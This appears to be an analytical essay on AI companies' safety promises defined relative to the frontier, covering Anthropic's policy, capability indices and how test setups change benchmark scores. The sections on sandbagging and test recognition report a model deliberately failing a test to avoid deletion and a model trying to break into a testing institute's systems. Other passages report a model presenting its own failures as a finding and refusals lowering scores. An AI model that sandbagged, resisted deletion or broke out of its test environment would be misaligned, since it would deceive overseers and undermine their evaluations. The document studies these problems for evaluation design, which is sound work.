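| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Applies | No rival to match |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Does not apply | Applies |
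| One rival with such a model is careless | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Too little to judge either way | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The last two situations are probably the most likely, and a race between careless companies is also the most dangerous. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even where the appendix doesn't apply, but it doesn't promise this. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

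Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decisions about risk and developing or releasing models. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

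If Anthropic redacts the public version of a risk report on a highly capable model so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions, outside experts must review the report. They can publish their criticisms, but the policy doesn't let them stop a release. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate document for its legal obligations, so breaking a promise in Appendix A would probably damage its reputation without leading to a fine.

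The first clause may already matter, because Anthropic's announcement on 10 November that it had met the threshold relied partly on future models. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The filing with the announcement doesn't identify the future models or give dates for them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, let alone whether it has clear evidence that no rival is about to do so.

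### How GovAI's researchers and critics responded

Williams and Freund, who write for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it formally but used the exception, or dropped it openly and reported more about risk. The third option seemed best to them, and they argue that the second would have given Anthropic a reason to understate the risk its models added. They also note that the old thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, because the consequences were so burdensome.

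They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in breach of a pause commitment would have caused a public outcry, and pausing would have credibly warned governments. A report that describes the risk as too high but defends the release will attract less attention. This worries them less than it worries others, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

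Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its commitment was binding, and they trusted its new promises less as a result. They have a point. Version 2.2 opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but it puts the exception for competitors in footnote 17, where a reader could easily have missed it.

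Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting, in which case one company would have lowered the standard for others. They argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei's two essays on pacing, which appeared months later, partly address that criticism. Williams and Freund's smaller proposals would not depend on rivals or on Congress. For example, Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or require board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

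### What each kind of promise requires someone to measure

To apply a fixed threshold, a company needs a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones and gives a result before the next model is ready. Anthropic has struggled with both requirements in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing such tests doesn't show that a model could help a real attacker in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a study finishes.

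Tests for automated AI research are no easier. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher. It conceded that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It then reworded the threshold in February, April and July, when it wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

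METR couldn't determine whether Anthropic had crossed the new threshold by mid-July, even with access to the company's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, just below the threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed it. Such data are far too imprecise to resolve a difference of 0.03, so deciding what to do when the answer is unclear matters more than the exact threshold.

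A relative promise requires information that rivals have good commercial reasons to withhold. To apply the first two clauses of Appendix A, Anthropic needs to know which companies have or will soon have a highly capable model, released or not, and how well their safeguards work. Published policies are little help in judging the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies set a measurable standard for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

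The two versions of Anthropic's policy also treat missing information in opposite ways. Under version 2.2, uncertainty about whether a model was dangerous led to stronger safeguards, while Appendix A does not commit Anthropic to waiting when it doesn't know where rivals stand.

Anthropic could change that by presuming that it leads unless it has clear evidence that a rival is close behind. To escape the duty to delay, it would then need to find only one such rival, which is far easier than showing that none exists. A rival that wanted Anthropic not to delay could supply the evidence. However, Anthropic would sometimes delay unnecessarily because a close rival had kept its progress secret.

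## Is there one frontier or several?

Judging any promise defined relative to the frontier requires ranking models. That is easy if the same model is best at coding, mathematics and office work. If each field has a different leader, a company can advance the frontier in one field while trailing in the rest, and whether it kept its promise depends on which field the judge looks at.

A model's rank on benchmarks in one field is a fairly good guide to its rank in another. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

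Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. That sum captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight and no field dominated, as would be expected if the sum reflected a general ability. Ho and colleagues' figure of 81% is higher partly because they fitted a separate curve to each benchmark and counted only benchmarks with many results.

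These figures overstate how well one scale separates models that compete at the same time. Suppose two companies each release a model in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Two tests both rank each year's models above the previous year's, but they disagree every year about which company is ahead. The rank correlation between the tests is still 0.83, higher than Epoch's median. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart differ on almost any task, and says this partly explains why METR's time horizon and FrontierMath are highly correlated even though current models differ on them. A promise almost always concerns models released within months of each other, where the evidence for a single scale is weakest.

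### The "Claudiness" dimension

After removing the general component, Epoch found a smaller one that was borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch called this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The remaining components were no larger than random data would produce.

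Two competing models from late 2025 led on different tests. GPT-5.2 had an ECI score of 155, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, against 152 for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two weeks earlier. GPT-5.2 led on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (32% to 5%) and on chess puzzles (48% to 14%). Claude led on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software (77% to 74%), and on a test of factual knowledge (46% to 37%).

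The difference has lasted, at least in software. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general ECI with versions that use only one field's benchmarks. Most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than their general score would predict. Claude's gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. In September, Lee reported a record mathematics score of 170 for GPT-6 Astra, but its software engineering score of 164 was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

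Epoch offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer can only improve performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve many of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

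The promises a company can reasonably make depend on which world is real. In a contingent world, Anthropic could stop advancing the abilities most useful for AI research while still improving its models at medicine or law. In a deep world, promising to hold back one ability would amount to promising to hold back all of them.

### A version of the ECI with four axes

In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index from one ability score per model to four because they wanted to include people as well as models. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the opposite, so a single scale can't rank people and models correctly on both tests.

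In this version, each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has a difficulty d, a score g that guessing would earn, and four positive weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it depends on each ability:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers did not decide in advance what the abilities would be. They named them afterwards from the benchmarks that depended on each one most purely:

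| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and another visual test | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, paid freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
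| Legacy question answering | Older tests, mostly saturated | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the best models |

The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the one-axis version. But the grid of models and benchmarks was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker. Repeated runs on those data alone produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently.

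The result is strong evidence that one scale can't cover both people and AI models. It is weaker evidence that AI models alone need more than one, because some of the improvement must come from fitting the human scores. A promise that compares AI companies only requires ranking the models. The limits Altman and Brockman proposed on how far AI should surpass human intelligence would need more than one axis, because the best models are already above every human group on one axis and below experts on another.

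### Epoch's test on its own work

A model's average benchmark score indicates how useful it is only if the benchmark tasks resemble the tasks people give it. Researchers on the ADeLe Team argue that it was fair to assume this resemblance for specialised models, but that the assumption no longer holds for general-purpose ones.

Epoch tested this on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards they would apply to an employee. A model's score is the share of those standards that its work met, and Epoch could hand over a task only if the model scored 100%. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief - October 23, 2026*, report that the test covered 11 tasks and six models. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

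A model can score 65% and still produce work that Epoch would reject. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its test runs never reached an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgement.

The tie ended in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level at the top of the ECI. No model met the employee standard. If Epoch kept the same tasks and grading, OpenAI's models have not improved at this work since October, despite their gain on the ECI.

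GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 rank in the opposite order on another test of professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and AI research. Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 16.4%. If all the tasks count equally, that lead is about six tasks, which could easily be luck. Epoch's 17-point gap is much larger but comes from only 11 tasks, so a model could fall that far behind by failing completely at two tasks that the other did almost perfectly. Together, the results show that a tie on the index can hide a large difference in particular kinds of work, though neither proves that the index is wrong.

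### Why a "small" advance is hard to define

A promise might allow small advances but forbid large ones. That requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability, just as one degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. Measurements can show roughly which model is better, but not by how much.

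He compares this to a mathematics test on which one person gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4. The first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Ranking the two requires only a loose connection between score and ability, while saying how much better one is requires a nearly exact connection.

Epoch AI says that the ECI is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this linearity depends on the curve Epoch chose to convert scores into capability. With a logistic curve, going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark counts as twice the gain of going from 27% to 50%. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores just as well but would give different spacing. He thinks the choice of curve hardly changes the overall picture of progress but can change the gaps between successive models, which have to be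 measured to judge whether a promise was kept.

Lewis considers the benchmarks themselves a bigger problem. People design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the tests change along with the models. He calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Many of the new ones test reasoning, and they arrived at about the same time as reasoning models. The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 could therefore come partly from the tests. METR's time horizon also accelerated that year, but Lewis suspects a similar flaw there, because METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. He calls his explanation far from conclusive.

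The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows what is at stake for a promise. Lewis gives their time horizons as 293 and 719 minutes:

| Scale | Size of the step |
|---|---|
| Minutes | +426, more than all previous progress put together |
| Doublings of the time horizon | 1.3 |
| Share of METR's tasks completed | About 8 percentage points, at Lewis's rate of 6 points per doubling |
| ECI | About 6 or 7 points, at Epoch's early estimate of 5 points per doubling |

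Anthropic could have called the step small on the third scale, and a critic could have called it the largest in history on the first. Percentages of an index are even less reliable, because the index's zero is arbitrary. A 5% advance on an ECI score of 174 is 8.7 points, or more than seven months of progress at the recent pace. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, a 5% advance would be 3.7 points.

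Lewis's argument is a much weaker objection to a promise that depends only on whether a model is ahead. It also doesn't rule out measuring distance in time. If a company's model today matches what the leader had six months ago, it is six months behind, however anyone rescales the scores. Mantell and Stewart use this measure when they report that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. A promise could therefore limit a company's lead in months. But nobody knows how long a new lead is until a rival catches up, so this limit works better for judging past conduct than for deciding whether to release a model tomorrow.

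### Ahead on any test, on all tests, or on the index

A promise that asks only whether a model is ahead still needs a rule for combining results that disagree. The two strongest public models in November 2026 show how much the rule matters:

| Model | GDPx | Epoch's work tasks | ECI | Ahead on either test? | Ahead on both tests? | Ahead on the index? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% | 65% | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | Yes | No | Too close to call |
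| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% | 82% | 174 | Yes | No | Too close to call |

Each model is ahead of the other if leading on any one test is enough, and neither is ahead if a model has to lead on all of them. The index doesn't clearly rank one above the other, which is common. In October, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 at 166, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. A different index might not have helped. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra the same score as Fable 5.1 in September, which casts doubt on the five-point gap that MindStudio reported.

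The any-test and all-test rules both become less reliable as the list of tests grows. If a new model is exactly as good as the best existing one, and luck decides which leads on each of ten tests, the new model has a 99.9% chance of leading on at least one and a 0.1% chance of leading on all ten. A clearly better model, with a 90% chance of leading on each test, would lead on all ten only 35% of the time. Real results are correlated across tests, so the effect is smaller in practice.

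A developer that wants to avoid its own promise could most easily exploit the rule that requires a lead on every test, because one bad result is enough. It may not even have to cause that result deliberately. Kan and colleagues think that Gemini 4 Neon leads GDPx in biology, despite scoring only 10.1% overall, probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more of the tasks. A company could truthfully say that its model was not ahead in biology when the model had merely refused to answer. A saturated test has the same effect. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is now 100%, so no model can beat it, and a promise that required a lead on that test would never apply again.

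The index is harder to exploit because a developer would have to hold down many scores at once. But Epoch warns that specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their field. A company could build a model that is the world's best at AI research but poor at everything else, and stay below the frontier on the index. Under the any-test rule, that model would count if the list included a test of AI research. But Gemini 4 Neon would also count if the list treated biology as a separate test.

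A reasonable compromise is to count a model as an advance if it leads by a stated margin in any of a few broad fields, each with its own index. Combining several benchmarks in each index reduces noise, and keeping the list of fields short limits false alarms. The fields should depend on the purpose of the promise. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, software engineering and AI research belong on the list, but a record in mathematics alone might not be a good reason to wait.

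### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy that developers behind the leaders could adopt, contains a rule of this general type. A company may treat its model as safe to develop and release, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, only if the model scores below a stated level on every listed benchmark. This is a version of the any-test rule, because a single score at or above its limit ends that status.

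The template has one list for general ability, with example tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and another for abilities closely related to specific dangers, such as laboratory protocols and finding software vulnerabilities. It leaves the limits blank but gives the scores of well-known models beside them as a guide, such as GPT-4o's 76.6% on the MATH mathematics test. The company is supposed to set its limits conservatively, below the best models of early 2024. The company must also not have trained the model specially on chemical or biological data.

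If the model fails any condition, the company must test it thoroughly for dangerous abilities, and a committee and an outside organisation decide which abilities they can rule out. For the rest, the company must have suitable safeguards or stop development and deployment until it does. A rule that triggers easily is therefore acceptable, because a false alarm means a round of testing but doesn't necessarily block the model. The same reasoning applies to a 14-day wait, but not to a promise never to release anything ahead of the frontier, where one lucky score could block a model.

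The template compares models with the best ones available on a set date, so it is closer to a fixed threshold than to a promise relative to the frontier. A developer far behind today's leaders could easily exceed the best models of early 2024. That suits METR's purpose, which is to find models that need closer examination, but a company that promised to stay behind the frontier would need to update the reference models regularly. The company also fills in the template's blanks itself, so it could leave out tests on which it expects to do well. An outsider should choose the list of tests, or at least approve it.

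### What would settle the question

Existing data can't show whether a single index is enough for models released at about the same time, because too few of them have been run on the same benchmarks. The most useful step would be for one tester to run a dozen leading models from the same few months on the same 30 varied benchmarks, several times each to measure the noise. Leaving out each benchmark in turn, the tester could calculate the models' general scores from the other 29 and check whether those scores predicted the models' order on the one left out. If they usually did, a single index would be good enough for most promises. If they did little better than chance after the tester set aside differences within the noise, promises would have to name particular fields.

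Epoch AI suggests another test, which is to see whether results still follow general capability on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has trained on. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model.

Developers do know, and they could test the deep and contingent explanations directly. A company could take one pretrained model, give one copy extra reinforcement learning in software engineering and another the same amount in biology, and measure both in every field. If each improved about as much outside its field as inside, the abilities would be hard to separate, and a promise about AI research alone would be hard to keep without slowing everything else. The leading companies have probably run similar experiments while deciding what to train on, and publishing the results would reveal less about their methods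 than publishing the training environments.

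## How much the test setup changes a model's score

Two companies can agree on a benchmark and still disagree about whose model leads on it, because either model may score lower than it could have. This shortfall, called the elicitation gap, is a bigger problem when comparing models than when scoring one.

With a single score, the direction of the error is known. Unless a model cheated or got lucky, it can do at least as well as it scored, so a company applying a fixed threshold can assume that the model is somewhat better than it looked. In a comparison, both scores are too low by unknown amounts, and the error can go either way:

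measured lead = true lead − (new model's gap − rival's gap)

Suppose a developer's new model would score 70 at its best and a rival's would score 68. If the tester underestimates the new model by 5 points and the rival by 1, the scores are 65 and 67, and the new model appears to be behind. If the tester instead underestimates the new model by 1 point and the rival by 5, the scores are 69 and 63, and the new model appears to lead by 6 points. If the tester underestimates both by the same amount, the new model's 2-point lead is unchanged.

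A developer usually knows how to get better results from its own model than from other developers' models, so even an honest comparison will tend to overstate its model's relative capability and trigger the promise too often. If the developer tested its own model less thoroughly to avoid the trigger, an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had done so deliberately or had run short of time.

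### The ARC-AGI-3 results of November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goals a model must work out by playing. A model scores well if it finishes the levels in about as few actions as people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups for the test. In the standard setup, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and must decide what to keep in written notes as it plays. In the adapted setup, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier steps, and the system condenses long conversations so the model can reuse its work.

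The two strongest public models of November rank in opposite order under the standard and adapted setups. The standard scores in the table come from Mowshowitz, and the adapted scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't specify the setup, but it lists GPT-6 Astra's adapted score instead of its standard one, so Fable's higher score is probably from an adapted setup too.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference |
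|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% | 18.7 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Leader | Fable, by 8.7 points | Astra, by 2.3 points | |

Either company could use these real results to show that it was behind. Anthropic could compare Fable's standard score with Astra's adapted score and report that it trailed by 21 points. OpenAI could compare Astra's standard score with Fable's adapted score and report that it trailed by more than 27.

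ARC Prize publishes both kinds of score because the standard setup shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, the adapted setup seems more relevant, because the company's researchers would be unlikely to use a model with part of its memory switched off. But the top adapted scores are close to the maximum. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 99.1%, which puts three companies within 2.3 points of each other, so no company would count as the leader under a promise that requires any reasonable margin.

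The same conditions can also handicap one model more than another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in July. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to work from summaries of long conversations. When OpenAI allowed both, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens.

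ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the standard setup was less neutral than it looked. Astra's larger gain in November is only weak evidence that the older interface had lowered its score, because Fable started at 79% and could not have gained more than 21 points.

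Comparisons over time also need the same setup. ARC Prize's table lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, an apparent rise of 92 points. On the standard setup, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, a rise of 55 points, so about 40% of the apparent rise came from changing the setup. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the setup's effect, because the new model was also much better. With similar settings in OpenAI's July experiment, Sol reached only 38%, although on a different set of games.

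### Thinking time, tools and attempts

Developers let users choose how much a model thinks before it acts, and ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort. The scores and the total cost of each run were:

| Thinking effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,000 | 98.4%, $18,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
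| Medium | 38.6%, $48,000 | 98.4%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

Changing the model's reasoning effort moved its score by up to 45 points on the standard setup but hardly at all on the adapted one. A tester therefore can't correct a standard score by adding a fixed number of points, because the gap between the setups was 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. The run at maximum effort cost the least on both setups, presumably because a model that plans better wastes fewer moves.

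Models don't always score best at their highest effort setting. Astra's top score came at high effort, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5 sometimes scores worse at its maximum. Testers often lack time to try every setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that, because of a short testing window in July, Opus 5 attempted ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort. It scored 30.2%, a record at the time, but that run doesn't show how it would have scored at other settings.

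Using far more computing power can still raise a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC-AGI within the cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. A company that wanted o3 to look weak could have chosen the lower score and pointed out, reasonably, that hardly any customer would pay for the computing power needed to reach the higher one.

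Giving a model tools changes what a test measures as well as the score. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare it directly with the human baseline because the human players had no such tools. For a promise about AI research, it would be strange to test a model without letting it use code, since every AI researcher does.

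The number of attempts is easy to overlook. Software developer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% on a test of reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) as success "within four attempts". If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, a 70% chance would produce that score, because all four attempts would fail only 0.8% of the time. A rival model that scored 80% with one attempt per task would be better but would appear 19 points worse.

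### Differences between published and independent scores

Even on a simple question-and-answer test, different testers can get different scores for the same model. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model averaged 55%, give or take 3 points, whereas the published score was 65%. Epoch attributes the difference to evaluation settings but can't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts or temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

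After Epoch's correction for guessing, those scores become 40% and 53%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the same model's two estimates would differ by more than 5 ECI points, or between four and five months of progress at the recent pace. The full index combines many benchmarks, so a difference this size on one of them would move it much less. Such differences would matter more if one company's published scores were consistently higher than independent ones.

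Some low scores are mostly due to formatting. Epoch marks an answer wrong if the model doesn't present it in the required form, and one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Safeguards can lower a score too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an outside test of long computer tasks in which Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks because it flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. The system then switched mid-task to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log, which a careless tester could have missed. The evaluators reported results both for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and for tasks where Opus 4.8 contributed. Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, so the score of 64.9 that put Fable 5 at the top of the company's index in June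 partly reflects Opus 4.8's work.

Whether to count refusals as failures depends on what the promise covers. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A promise about what ordinary customers can use could rely on Fable's scores. A promise that starts after training, like the 14-day wait, is about the underlying model, so the tester should use the version that refuses least.

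### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it infers that it is being tested and that a high score would lead its developer to restrict, retrain or delete it, it may give wrong answers on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. If a new model sandbags, it will look further behind its rivals than it is.

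Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is a serious problem for alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test and less when researchers added it.

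The finding bears only indirectly on capability scores. Suspecting a test doesn't help a model prove a theorem, and most benchmark questions look like exam questions. A capability score becomes unreliable if the model also prefers a low score and acts on that preference, and the 96% is not evidence that it does either. Outsiders know little about how test recognition affects the behaviour of even Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's audit found signs that test recognition shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

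Reading what a model writes is a poor way to check whether it is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). According to IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. A better check is to train a copy of the model briefly on a few correct answers. If its score on different questions then rises far more than so little training could explain, the model was probably sandbagging.

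Cheating makes a score too high. The AI Security Institute found that models tried to cheat in its capability tests, and it regards its count as a minimum because its monitor may miss some attempts. When a configuration error made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. Testers comparing two models need to look equally hard for cheating in both, because throwing out only one model's successful cheats lowers only that model's score.

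### Relative capability assessments

AI companies already compare models for safety purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a relative capability assessment. If a new model consistently scores lower on biology tests than a model the developer earlier judged safe without safeguards, the developer can infer that the new model is also acceptably safe. The developer can infer the same if the new model performs similarly to a model that specific safeguards have made safe, and will be released with those safeguards. The Forum considers such comparisons usually sufficient for models behind the frontier. Stronger models may need more direct tests, such as a test of whether novices with access to the model can carry out laboratory work.

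The Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate with broader abilities, still separate the strongest models, and vary their prompts enough that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. ARC-AGI-3 on its adapted setup no longer separates the strongest models. The Forum also advises testers to prompt the models consistently, deal with test questions that have leaked into training data, and distinguish a model that can't answer from one that refuses. If the result is close to a safety threshold, the developer should consider deeper tests.

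Most of this advice would suit a frontier-relative promise, but consistent prompting needs care because, as ARC-AGI-3 shows, identical settings can hold back one model more than another. It would be fairer to put equal effort into finding good settings for each model and then publish those settings. A promise also requires comparing a new model with rivals' models, not just with the developer's own older ones. A developer can rerun its own models with full access, but it can test a rival's model only through whatever interface the rival sells.

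### Ways to allow for the gap

Testers can give both models equal budgets, but they have to decide what to make equal. If spending is equal, the company with lower prices gets more computing, and a company can change its prices at any time. An equal number of tokens favours a model that reasons concisely. The effect of a budget also depends on the scoring rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as wrong, so a tight limit penalises a slow model. The leaderboard's notes mention a limit of $10,000, though all 12 Astra runs cost more than $17,000. It would be safer to run both models at several budgets and see whether the same one leads at every budget.

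Taking each model's best score across setups, as the ECI does, makes it harder for a developer to hide a good result, but it also favors models that are run more often. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 3 points above the model's true level, and the best of two only about 1 point. A developer could raise the frontier by about 2 points by running its rival's model ten times instead of twice. Testers can avoid this by running every setup the same number of times, averaging the runs for each setup, and comparing each model's best average.

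A safety margin allows for higher scores under settings that nobody has tried. The developer would add a few points to the new model's score and nothing to the rival's, because the rival is known to reach at least its measured score. The margin can't make up for a bad setup, however. The difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups, using each model's best score, was 19 points for Fable 5.2, 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 37 for GPT-6 Astra. A 37-point margin would make nearly every strong model count as an advance. A margin of a few points is more sensible once the tester has tried the developer's recommended settings and further changes have stopped helping.

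Retesting a model after release lets many more people look for a better setup, but it takes time. OpenAI published its improved settings for GPT-5.6 Sol 20 days after the date ARC Prize lists for the model's original result, and by then a 14-day wait would have ended. A promise could still require the company to add the missed days to the wait for its next model, so that it would gain little from light testing.

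### An experiment to measure the gap

To find out how large a margin they need, the companies could have the developer's staff, a rival's staff and an independent group each try to get the highest score from the same two leading models on tasks that none of them had seen. Each team would have the same staff time and computing budget, and would report its best score after one day, one week and four weeks. The difference between the developer's result and the independent group's would show how much the score depends on inside knowledge. If scores were still rising between the first and fourth weeks, a quick test before a 14-day wait would need a large margin.

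The organisers could pay some of the independent testers for a high score and others a flat fee to see whether incentives matter. They could also check for sandbagging by training copies of both models on a few correct answers. Three teams testing two models at three deadlines, with three runs per combination, would make 54 final runs. At about $20,000 each, close to what ARC Prize spent on Astra with the adapted setup, these runs would cost a little over $1 million, plus staff time and practice runs.

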